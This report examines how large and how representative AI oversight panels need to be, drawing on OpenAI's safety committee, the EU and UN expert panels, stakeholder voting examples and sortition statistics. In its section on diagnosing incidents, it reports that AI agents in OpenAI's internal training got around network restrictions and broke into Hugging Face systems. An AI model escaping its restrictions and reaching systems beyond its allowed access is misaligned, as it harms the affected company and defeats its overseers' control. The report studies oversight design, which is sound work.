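# How Large and How Representative AI Oversight Panels Need to Be

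## What it means for a panel to stand in for the public

An AI oversight body is a group with a mandate to advise on, review or decide how an organisation builds, releases or uses AI systems. Some of these bodies are very small. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had four members when it became independent in September 2024: a professor of machine learning, the head of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee still had four members a year later (Fortune, 2025). That number may have changed, since Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would also serve on the committee.

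The Canadian government consulted much more widely in October 2025, while preparing a national AI strategy. It invited the public to send in views and collected more than 11,000 submissions in 30 days, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

OpenAI's committee and the Canadian public faced different questions, but suppose both had been asked whether a company should release a powerful new model. The four committee members could read the safety evaluations, meet, and decide the next day. The 11,000 Canadians would raise a wider range of concerns than any four people would, but most would not have seen the evaluations, and someone would still have to turn their answers into one decision. This report is about when the four may decide in place of the 11,000, and how many members a panel would need if four are too few.

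### Panels, populations and stakeholders

A panel is the k members of an oversight body who consider a given question. The population is the n people in whose place the panel decides. For OpenAI's original committee, k was 4, but n is much harder to determine because the population could be OpenAI's users, the citizens of the United States, or everyone a dangerous model might harm.

One way to choose a panel's size, n, is to start with the people affected. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss who should rate a model's answers during training. They start with a "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system will affect and whose preferences should ideally count. If developers cannot ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing a smaller group whose feedback would lead to nearly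 the same result. They add that somebody else may have to speak for small children and animals. In this report, a stakeholder is a person or group that an AI decision affects, or that has a recognised interest in it. The law review essay *Voices In, Voices Out* draws on both democracy and principles of regulatory design to argue for hearing stakeholders.

Oversight bodies differ in power as well as size. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists both Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and a Microsoft committee that only advises the company's leadership. Strong internal oversight is uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that a board-level risk committee provides oversight at three of the 12 AI providers it covers. At most of the 12, the chief executive keeps wide discretion over whether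 to go ahead.

A mini-public is a panel of ordinary people chosen by lottery, usually with quotas for traits such as age and gender. Its members learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, which has around 50 to 150 members according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. A citizens' jury is smaller and meets for less time. A broad consultation instead invites the whole population, or as much of it as will answer, to give its views, and takes little of each person's time. Some writers want much more broad consultation, and Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that AI models already make it possible to put one question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week.

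The two methods can work on the same question. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden in which more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then drew 41 of them by lot to reflect the borough's population, and the 41 spent three online sessions on the subject before their ideas went back to everyone else. The topic was social care rather than AI, but the trade-off is the same everywhere. Over a thousand people each gave a short answer, while only a few dozen had time to learn and change their minds.

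### Three tests of standing in

People who say a panel "represents" the public may mean any of three things, and one can be true of a panel without the others.

- Outcome match: would the population have decided the same, if it had had the time and information to think the question through?
- Acceptance: do people outside the panel comply with the decision and trust those who made it?
- Authority: does the panel have the right to decide?

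A body with formal authority can quickly lose it if others do not accept its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Boards ordinarily have that power, but as Nover recounts in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, the company's staff and its lead investor, Microsoft, pressed for Altman's return. He came back, and most of the board members resigned.

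Outside experts appear to have more public trust than authority. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over the federal government and industry to deal with guardrails for AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds that independent evaluators of the most advanced models can examine them and give warnings but cannot stop a release. The survey is only weak evidence that the public would accept experts' decisions, because respondents who say they trust experts have not yet had to live with a ruling they dislike.

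A panel may also match the public's considered view without having the right to impose it. Irish citizens' assemblies are a plausible example. Organisers pick the members to reflect the population and give them time to learn, so that their conclusion is a fair guess at what an informed public would say. But the Institute for Government notes that the Irish government can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

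Authority also depends on whom a decision binds. OpenAI gave its committee its powers, which is enough for decisions about OpenAI's own products but does not by itself entitle the committee to decide how much danger the public should bear. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law can claim legitimacy because the political community is its author, which is not true of a company committee's rulings.

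Outcome match is the hardest of the three to observe, as the Canadian case shows. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, consulted the public for 30 days and gave an expert task force the same period. His right to seek advice was not in doubt, but some critics did not accept the process. CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) describes complaints that the task force leaned towards industry, and an open letter in which more than 160 signatories rejected the government's approach and announced their own consultation. In a Leger poll, 85 per cent of respondents said that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, but only three of the government's 26 consultation questions dealt with safety and public trust. This suggests a mismatch of emphasis but cannot prove a mismatch of outcome, because a poll records what people think before they have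 studied a question, and the letter's signatories are not a representative sample of the country.

The 11,000 submissions do not settle the question either, because the people who sent them chose to take part. Officials used several language models to sort more than 64,000 individual responses into themes, and BetaKit pointed out that the published summary omitted the number of respondents behind each view. A very large k does not guarantee outcome match if nobody knows who answered or how the officials weighed the answers.

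### Four tasks for a panel

How much each test matters depends on what the panel has to do. In the forum essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) distinguishes four tasks that people tend to lump together as "AI governance": stating values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether an institution acted properly. These tasks differ in how much speed, secrecy and expertise they require.

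Stating values means saying what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept to get it. This seldom has to be done within days, and members don't need a company's secrets to discuss, say, whether cheaper medical research would justify a somewhat higher chance of misuse. They do need experts to tell them what the risks are, but a virologist has no special claim to say which risks are worth taking. Mini-publics are well suited to this task, and outcome match is the most important test for it. Small technical bodies can end up making these value judgments without anyone explicitly deciding that they should. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) raised this concern about the European Union's AI Act, because policymakers appeared to be relying on technical standards for detailed guidance on protecting fundamental rights. It argued that the bodies that write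 standards seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret human rights law. The institute called its own evidence inconclusive, since it had limited public information and comments from a small number of experts.

Diagnosing an incident is nearly the opposite case. Outcome match matters less, because the panel has to be right about what happened, and that does not depend on what anybody prefers. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. If the company's own engineers took that long, a panel of lay people would have had little chance. The Institute for Government's figures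 put the average citizens' assembly at 17 weeks from first meeting to last, which is longer than the period from May to the end of July. Details of a security hole are also dangerous to share, and a panel of 85 is more likely to leak them than a panel of four.

But secrecy can also undermine a small expert panel. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Altman had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects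 to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Even expert assessors can only evaluate what they can see, and outsiders who know about the restrictions have less reason to accept a favourable assessment.

In an emergency, speed matters more than almost anything else, because somebody must decide within hours whether to shut a system down and there is no time to convene anyone. The choice still involves values, since a shutdown hurts the people who rely on the system and a delay exposes others to harm. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level they set while markets were calm. Under such an arrangement, the small panel has authority because it applies a rule that a wider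 group helped to make. It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI, because a trading halt depends on one number that everyone can see, while an AI incident may be of a kind that nobody anticipated when the limits were set.

A panel that judges an institution afterwards is again free of time pressure. Some information remains secret, and reconstructing what happened takes some expertise, but lay people can handle the central question. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' scheme, reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, asking whether those in charge disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would read a summary. The institution could classify a record's content but never hide its existence. Xiyue considers judging institutions afterwards, like stating values, well suited to an assembly.

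Real decisions mix diagnosis with value judgments. A panel of four may be well equipped to determine whether a new model can help someone break into a power grid. But deciding whether to release the model anyway is largely a matter of values, and the panel may have no particular standing to make that decision.

### A release decision in numbers

This report uses one example throughout. A company has trained a powerful model and can release it generally (option A), release it to vetted users only (option B) or hold it back (option C). OpenAI took option C in September 2026 with a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's bar for staying within the scope of its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News attributed that decision to the company, but in the example a panel decides. The population divides into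 three blocs once it has learned about the model.

| Share of the population | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A (general release) | B (vetted users) | C (hold) |
| 55% | B (vetted users) | C (hold) | A (general release) |
| 20% | C (hold) | A (general release) | B (vetted users) |

The 25 per cent bloc wants the model released as widely as possible. The 55 per cent bloc fears general release most and would rather have no release at all. The 20 per cent bloc would hold the model back, but considers privileged access the worst outcome because its members think that if anyone has the model, everyone should.

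A simple way to compare the options, taken from social choice theory (the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision), is to put them to the vote two at a time. Between A and B, the 55 per cent bloc votes for B and the other two blocs vote for A, so B wins by 55 to 45. Between B and C, the 55 and 25 per cent blocs vote for B, so B wins by 80 to 20. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A panel passes the test of outcome match if it chooses B, but that would not guarantee acceptance, because a fifth of the population likes B least.

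A Condorcet winner need not exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle and every option loses to another. In the release example, moving two seats is enough to create such a cycle. A panel of 20 that mirrored the population exactly would have 5, 11 and 4 members from the three blocs, and B would win. If the largest bloc lost one seat to each of the others, the split would be 6, 9 and 5. The panel would then have no Condorcet winner, because A would beat B by 11 to 9, while B would still beat C by 15 to 5 and C would still beat A by 14 to 6.

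## Who gets a seat: lottery, stakeholder groups, experts and trustees

In the release example, changing who held two of the 20 seats left the panel without a Condorcet winner, even though its size stayed the same. Organisers can fill a seat in four main ways: draw a member by lot, let a stakeholder group send a delegate, appoint an expert in a personal capacity, or appoint a trustee. An expert appointed this way gives a professional opinion and takes no instructions from an employer or a government. A trustee holds power for the benefit of other people and uses personal judgement to decide what is good for them.

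### Resembling people, acting for them and having their authorisation

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representing" someone, three of which matter for oversight panels. A representative can resemble people, as a good sample resembles the batch it came from, act for them, as a lawyer acts for a client, or have their authorisation, as an elected mayor does.

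One of these relationships often exists without the others. A citizens' jury may closely resemble its town even though the town never voted for it. A lawyer can act well for a child despite having almost nothing in common with them. Pitkin also saw a weakness in relying on resemblance alone, because people can answer for what they do but not for what they are like. The four kinds of seat rely on these relationships to different degrees.

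| Seat | Whom the member answers to | What justifies the seat | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Nobody in particular | Equal chances, and likeness to the population | Many people decline, and those who accept have no mandate |
| Stakeholder delegate | The group that sent the member | The group knows its own interests | The organiser picks the wrong groups, or the delegate speaks for few of their members |
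| Expert in a personal capacity | Professional standards and the appointing body | Knowledge | Undisclosed ties, or value judgments that pass for technical ones |
| Trustee | The purpose of the trust, and sometimes a court | Independent judgement for people who cannot act for themselves | The people it is meant to benefit cannot remove a bad trustee |

Members chosen by lottery owe nothing to a party, employer or campaign, and companies do not know in advance whom to lobby. But people who dislike the result cannot vote the members out. A small draw can also, by chance, include no one from a minority group. The European Union, the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for communications technology) all filled new AI bodies in 2026, and none of them used a lottery.

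### Trustees and company boards

Future generations cannot send a delegate, so somebody has to use judgement on their behalf. Elected politicians have sometimes claimed the right to follow their own judgement too. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament owed them his judgement, even when it went against their opinion. But Bristol's voters, unlike future generations, could vote him out, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest when he saw he would lose.

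People outside an AI company have no such remedy. The four members of OpenAI's safety committee act much like trustees, since they can delay a release for the sake of people who had no part in choosing them. Anthropic calls the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust trustees, and they elect part of the company's board.

Because outsiders cannot remove trustees, it matters a great deal who picks the first ones. According to Schuett, a company's directors can appoint an ethics board's founding members themselves or set up a formation committee to do it. Schuett prefers a committee in many cases, because the people who choose need enough time and expertise. Selection can go wrong, as it did with Google's eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

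Schuett also thinks a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Schuett would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. These rules would protect a trustee who approves every release as much as one who blocks a profitable release. A board that picks its own successors is also accountable to even fewer people than one the company picks.

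Members of a purely advisory board have little leverage over a company except the threat of resigning. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an 11-member ethics board. Nine members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. The resignations were a public protest, but they also effectively ended the board. Axon later set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of products.

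The company boards on Schuett's list from 2023 range from the seven-member British half of Axon's new council to Meta's Oversight Board, with 22 members. Schuett puts most boards at between 10 and 20. A larger board can take on more cases, go into more detail and include a wider mix of people, but discussion and agreement are easier on a smaller one, and the company may struggle to find enough qualified people for a larger one. Schuett's rule of thumb is that membership should grow with the workload.

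Conflicts of interest also do more damage on a small committee. One member with a stake in the outcome holds a quarter of the votes on a committee of four, but a fortieth on a panel of 40. If that member steps aside, the committee of four may lose the only person who understood the technical evidence.

Schuett recommends technical, ethical and legal expertise for most boards, and diversity of gender, race and region, with adequate representation of historically marginalised communities. Senior people can more easily get information and make management listen, which matters most on a board that can only advise. Well-known people bring publicity, but a very controversial appointment may put off other candidates.

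What a board can do also depends on how much time its members give it. Axon's first board had two official meetings a year, and the company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. A part-time board may be able to comment on a policy, but Schuett doubts that it could properly review how a company manages its risks. Full-time members would understand the company better, but they would be harder to recruit and would depend on the company they oversee for their living.

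### Experts in Brussels and New York

Public bodies that appoint experts have recently chosen much larger panels. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced two advisory groups for the EU's AI Act, a Scientific Panel of experts and an Advisory Forum of stakeholders. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They work mainly on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

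The panel can trigger an investigation but cannot itself stop a model's release. If it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority, and the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the company. Members can also ask for a company's documents without issuing an alert if a third of the panel (20 of the 60) supports the request, though the AI Office may refuse. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

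The selection rules combine expertise with geographical representation. There should be at least one expert, and no more than three, from each country in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area. At least 80 per cent of the experts must come from these countries. On the European Commission's published member list, 50 of the 60 do, or 83 per cent. Seven countries have three experts, but Liechtenstein has none, so the Commission seems to have treated the minimum as a target. When two candidates were equally qualified, it preferred the one from the under-represented gender.

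A quota allocates the panel's seats by nationality, even though members are forbidden to take instructions from their governments. A Maltese expert, for example, does not act for Malta and was not authorised by its voters. The quota makes it more likely that somebody on the panel knows a given country's language and institutions, and governments may more readily accept advice from a panel that includes one of their nationals. Neither advantage would be evidence that the panel shares the European public's views, since 60 AI specialists differ from their fellow citizens in education and in how much they think about AI.

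The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to non-military AI and directs it to summarise research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

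More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats on the United Nations' AI panel, or about 65 for each seat. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then nominated one person for each seat, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the UN's answers to common questions. Its members come from 37 countries, so more than 150 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on it.

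Governments had argued about whether the experts should have any link to states. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Because the two sides could not agree, the resolution gives little detail on how the panel should work, and the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules of procedure that they will then administer.

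### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The United States was one of several critics of the panel's membership in 2026. It complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported, and said that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, which gives it no such authority. The complaint about transparency has more merit. The General Assembly had asked for an open call with published criteria, and the UN named the agencies that reviewed the applications, but unsuccessful candidates could not learn from this why others were chosen.

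Other critics worried more about companies than about governments. Oweke pointed out that four of the 40 experts hold their main job at large American technology firms, which the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The four employees of American firms cannot outvote the rest of the panel, but they could still have disproportionate influence because they may know things about unreleased systems that their colleagues cannot check.

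The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report came without declarations of individual members' interests. The panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not said how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report gave so much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, which are the research subjects of some of the panel's best-known members. They stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

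In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie through a donor is less direct than a salary from an AI company, and showing that it affected the panel's report would require separate evidence.

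The UN's general position predates these criticisms. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres said in February that the members would serve in their personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution". For the four company employees, this can only mean that they take no instructions from their employers. The General Assembly's terms also require candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and to keep doing so while on the panel. But these disclosures do not help readers decide how far to trust the report unless they are published. Guterres's assurance also does not address the later complaint about donors.

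These disputes matter even if every member is honest, because people may reject a panel's findings even when the science is right. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which governs expert panels at the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent the people who wrote it.

The EU was stricter about company ties. Under the European Commission's (2025) rules, experts on its Scientific Panel should be independent of any AI provider. The Commission also publishes each member's biography and declaration of interests. This includes the declaration of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one. The UN panel's July report did not include his interests.

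Even the EU's rule may not go far enough. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the Commission cannot manage every conflict of interest. It added that a company could challenge a decision in court if the panel behind it was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceuticals case in which such a challenge succeeded. But a rule strict enough to exclude everyone with indirect industry funding would also exclude many of the people who understand the newest models.

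Panels can use company experts without giving them a full seat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, but allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Tucker and colleagues would add a standing conflict-of-interest committee, rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding, so that no donor could be linked to a particular piece of work. They cite the European Medicines Agency, which publishes members' disclosure forms in a searchable database, as the most open example. The IPCC, the climate panel, has a committee review its members' forms but keeps them confidential.

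### Who defines a stakeholder group, and who speaks for it

Stakeholder delegates are supposed to take sides, unlike experts, whose ties to a company are a problem because their seats depend on impartiality. The EU's Advisory Forum has 174 members, whom the European Commission chose from more than 700 applications across civil society, academia and industry, including small firms and start-ups. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. They elect their own co-chairs and write opinions when the Commission or member states' representatives ask for them. Five organisations have permanent places: the EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the three European standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute was already worried about the standards bodies' role in interpreting rights under the AI Act.

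The Commission chose the Forum's members from among those who applied. In Pitkin's terms, the Commission authorised them to advise it, but the people whose interests they voice did not authorise them to speak. Some applicants have a stronger claim to represent people than others do. A trade union with elected officers can show that its members had a say in its position, while a small campaign group may speak for thousands of people who have never heard of it. Weak claims would matter a good deal if the Forum could block a release, but they matter less while it only gives advice, because the Commission can discount them.

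In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving stakeholders power over high-risk uses of AI, including a veto. They divide stakeholders into seven categories: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. They concede that it is unclear how to identify and legitimise a community's representatives. The choice of categories settles much of the outcome. If each category had one vote, practitioners, researchers and industry would need just one ally for a majority, while everyone whom AI might harm would share a single vote. A list with separate places for patients, workers and schoolchildren would give more weight to the people affected and be just as easy to defend. Many people also belong to several groups. A nurse whose hospital uses an AI system is a worker,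 a user and sometimes a patient.

Groups that already have a recognised leader tend to be the easiest to invite. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission first met in July 2026, co-chaired by Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame. Benioff said it would bring together those who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and represent communities. But of the nine people Common Dreams named, drawing on a report by Axios, six were company leaders, from Salesforce, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. The other three were the presidents of Rwanda and Estonia and the head of the ITU, and policymakers from five more countries were due to join. Executives, unlike independent experts, can commit their companies to what the commission agrees. For the same reason, it would be hard to rely on this commission to judge those companies.

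Panel members can also be authorised by the person they advise. The January 2025 executive order that re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the US president's main science council, allows it up to 24 members and lets the president choose the outside members. He has every right to choose his own advisers, and they may advise him well, but they have their seats because he wants their advice. That gives them no claim to speak for the public, whatever their occupations.

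### One seat per group is not one share per person

When groups of very different sizes get equal seats, people in the smaller groups have far more weight. India and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one national each on the UN panel, although India has roughly 30,000 times as many people. Germany can have at most three experts on the EU panel, or one for about 28 million people, while Malta has one for fewer than 600,000. This is a serious problem when members vote on behalf of their populations, but it does little harm when they are there to assess evidence, because the soundness of an argument about a model's risks doesn't depend on the size of the country it comes from.

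In the release example, suppose each of the three blocs sends one spokesperson. The bloc with 20 per cent of the population and the bloc with 55 per cent then each have a third of the votes, so each person in the smaller bloc counts for 2.75 times as much as each person in the larger one. The population prefers release to vetted users (B) over general release (A) by 55 to 45, but the spokespeople prefer A by two votes to one, and equal seats also create a voting cycle.

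The smaller bloc could gain even more by splitting in two. If half of its members form a group of open-source developers and the other half a group of academic researchers, and the organiser recognises both, the bloc gets two of the four seats. It still makes up only a fifth of the population, and nobody's opinion has changed.

Even when stakeholder groups are equal in size, a panel of their spokespeople can approve something most members oppose, because each spokesperson usually casts one vote for a divided membership. Suppose there are three groups of 100 people. In two of them, 51 people favour a release and 49 oppose it, and in the third, all 100 oppose it. If each spokesperson follows the majority of their group, the panel approves the release by two votes to one, although only 102 of the 300 people (34 per cent) favour it.

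An obvious repair is to weight each spokesperson's vote by the size of the group. In the release example the weights would be 25, 55 and 20. But the spokesperson with 55 votes then wins every time, and the other two might as well stay at home. Adjusting the weights cannot fix this. When three people decide by simple majority, either one of them has more than half of the votes and always wins, or nobody does and any two can outvote the third. In the second case all three have equal power, whatever their exact weights. (An exact half is the only exception, and it produces deadlocks.)

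Several members per bloc work better than one. The panel of 20 that mirrored the population had 5, 11 and 4 members from the three blocs. The largest bloc still had a majority, as it should, since it is a majority of the population. But the decision no longer depended on one person, who might misjudge what the bloc wanted or give in to pressure. Two of the 11 would have had to switch from B to A for A to beat B. Members of a bloc could also disagree openly, whereas a single spokesperson has to hide or ignore the disagreement.

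However, an organiser must know how large each bloc is to allocate seats in these proportions, whereas a lottery can be run without that information. The shares in the example describe what people think after learning about the model, so nobody can know them when setting up the panel.

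## Drawing members by lot: how many it takes to mirror a population

Choosing members by lottery is called sortition. If everyone has the same chance of a seat, each group will, on average, get seats in proportion to its size. How closely a particular panel resembles the population depends on how many members the organisers draw and who agrees to serve.

### From invitation to panel

Organisers of a civic lottery first invite people at random. For a British citizens' assembly, they usually send 5,000 to 10,000 letters to random postcodes, according to *3. Representative*, part of a standard for such assemblies from the public participation charity Involve. People willing to serve register and answer questions about themselves, and they form the pool. The organisers then set quotas, the minimum and maximum number of seats for people with each trait. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’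 assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must have between 19 and 21 women. Finally, a computer program draws members from the pool so that the panel meets every quota.

Even the invitations are not perfectly random. Spada, in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, points out that no country has a complete list of its residents, and that electoral rolls, address files and telephone lists all leave people out. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers must decide how many letters each municipality should get. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes algorithms for this and tests them on data from the German citizens' assembly on nutrition. When letters go to households and only one person per address may take part, somebody who lives alone has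 a better chance of being chosen than somebody who shares a home with four other adults.

Most people who get a letter do not volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues put typical response rates at between 2 and 5 per cent, so 10,000 letters might produce 300 volunteers. Some organisers get much higher rates. The British citizens' assembly on Brexit in 2017 contacted 5,000 people, of whom 1,155 (23 per cent) agreed to enter the pool. Spada thinks controversial topics and shorter events raise the rate. Carson reports in *Sample Size for Mini-Publics* that more than a third of those invited to the Australian Citizens' Parliament accepted.

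### Why the size of the population hardly matters

Suppose for now that everyone invited accepts. If a share p of the population has some trait, the share on a random panel of k members will differ from p by chance. The usual measure of this difference is the standard error, the square root of p(1-p)/k. If the panel is reasonably large, its share falls within one standard error of p about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95 per cent of the time. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many members.

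The size of the population, n, does not appear in this formula. In the release example, a person picked at random has a 55 per cent chance of belonging to the largest bloc, whether the population is a town or a continent, and a panel of 100 is 100 such picks. Population size matters only when the panel is a sizeable fraction of the population, because organisers cannot pick the same person twice. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the standard error by the square root of (n-k)/(n-1). For a panel of 100 drawn from an evenly split population, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points in a village of 1,000, and 5.0 points in a town of 10,000 or a country of 40 million.

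| Members (k) | Standard error if the population is evenly split | Chance of having nobody from a 5% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 points | 77% |
| 12 | 14.4 points | 54% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 5% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | practically zero |

We can learn almost nothing about the population from five members drawn by lot. A panel of 20 is still quite unreliable. Its standard error for the 55 per cent bloc is 11 points, or 2.2 seats, so the bloc could easily fall two seats short of its share, which was enough to produce a voting cycle in the release example. Such a panel might still decide as the public would, depending on the options and on how members vote.

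Involve says that national assemblies typically need more members than local ones. A country usually contains more regions and minorities than a town does, and organisers want people to see somebody like themselves on the panel. This is consistent with the formula, because the extra members are there to represent the additional groups. A small but very diverse city would need the larger number too.

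### Where the usual sizes come from

The usual sizes of juries and assemblies come more from tradition and practical experience than from statistics. According to *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025), the 12-person trial jury supposedly goes back to a Welsh king who chose the number in 725 to match the 12 apostles. When Ned Crosby developed citizens' juries in the United States, he copied the look of a criminal jury and used 12 to 15 people. Carson, the research director of the newDemocracy Foundation in Australia, writes that these juries were not necessarily meant to be fully representative.

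Australian juries grew to 20 or 25 members. Decision makers had complained that 12 to 15 people were too few to represent the wider population, so newDemocracy tried groups of 40 or more and found that they worked just as well, since members do much of their work in small groups. It now considers 35 to 43 people enough for a descriptive match, meaning that the members visibly resemble the population, but does not claim that a group of that size is statistically representative.

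For a 2016 jury in South Australia, newDemocracy used a statistical target. It wanted any group's share of the jury to be within 7 percentage points of its share of the population 99 per cent of the time, which takes about 340 people. Opinion polls normally aim for a smaller margin. Carson argues that a jury looking for common ground can tolerate a wider one, but that a 10 per cent chance of falling outside it would be too high for such an expensive process.

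Involve's standard lists 40 members as essential for a citizens' assembly, 100 as desirable and 50 to 200 as typical. Most mini-publics that Spada knows of have about 70 members or fewer. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who proposed mini-publics more than three decades ago, wanted 1,000 members. If half the population holds a view, the standard error on a panel of 70 is 6 percentage points, so 40 or 60 per cent of the members could easily hold that view before any discussion.

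### Having one member from a group is not knowing what the group thinks

The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. If a group makes up a share p of the population, one random pick misses it with probability 1-p, and k picks all miss it with probability (1-p)^k. A panel of 12 therefore has a 54 per cent chance (0.95^12) of including no one from a 5 per cent minority. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, a panel needs 59 members, or 299 if the group makes up 1 per cent of the population.

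One panel member from the minority can raise a problem nobody else had thought of, but is a very poor guide to what the group thinks. Suppose that 60 per cent of the group favour releasing a model to vetted users and 40 per cent oppose it. A single member picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of being an opponent. A random panel of 60 would include three members of the group on average, and there is still a 35 per cent chance that most of those three would oppose release. Estimating the group's opinion to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 96 of its members. A panel that mirrored the population would need about 1,900 members to include that many.

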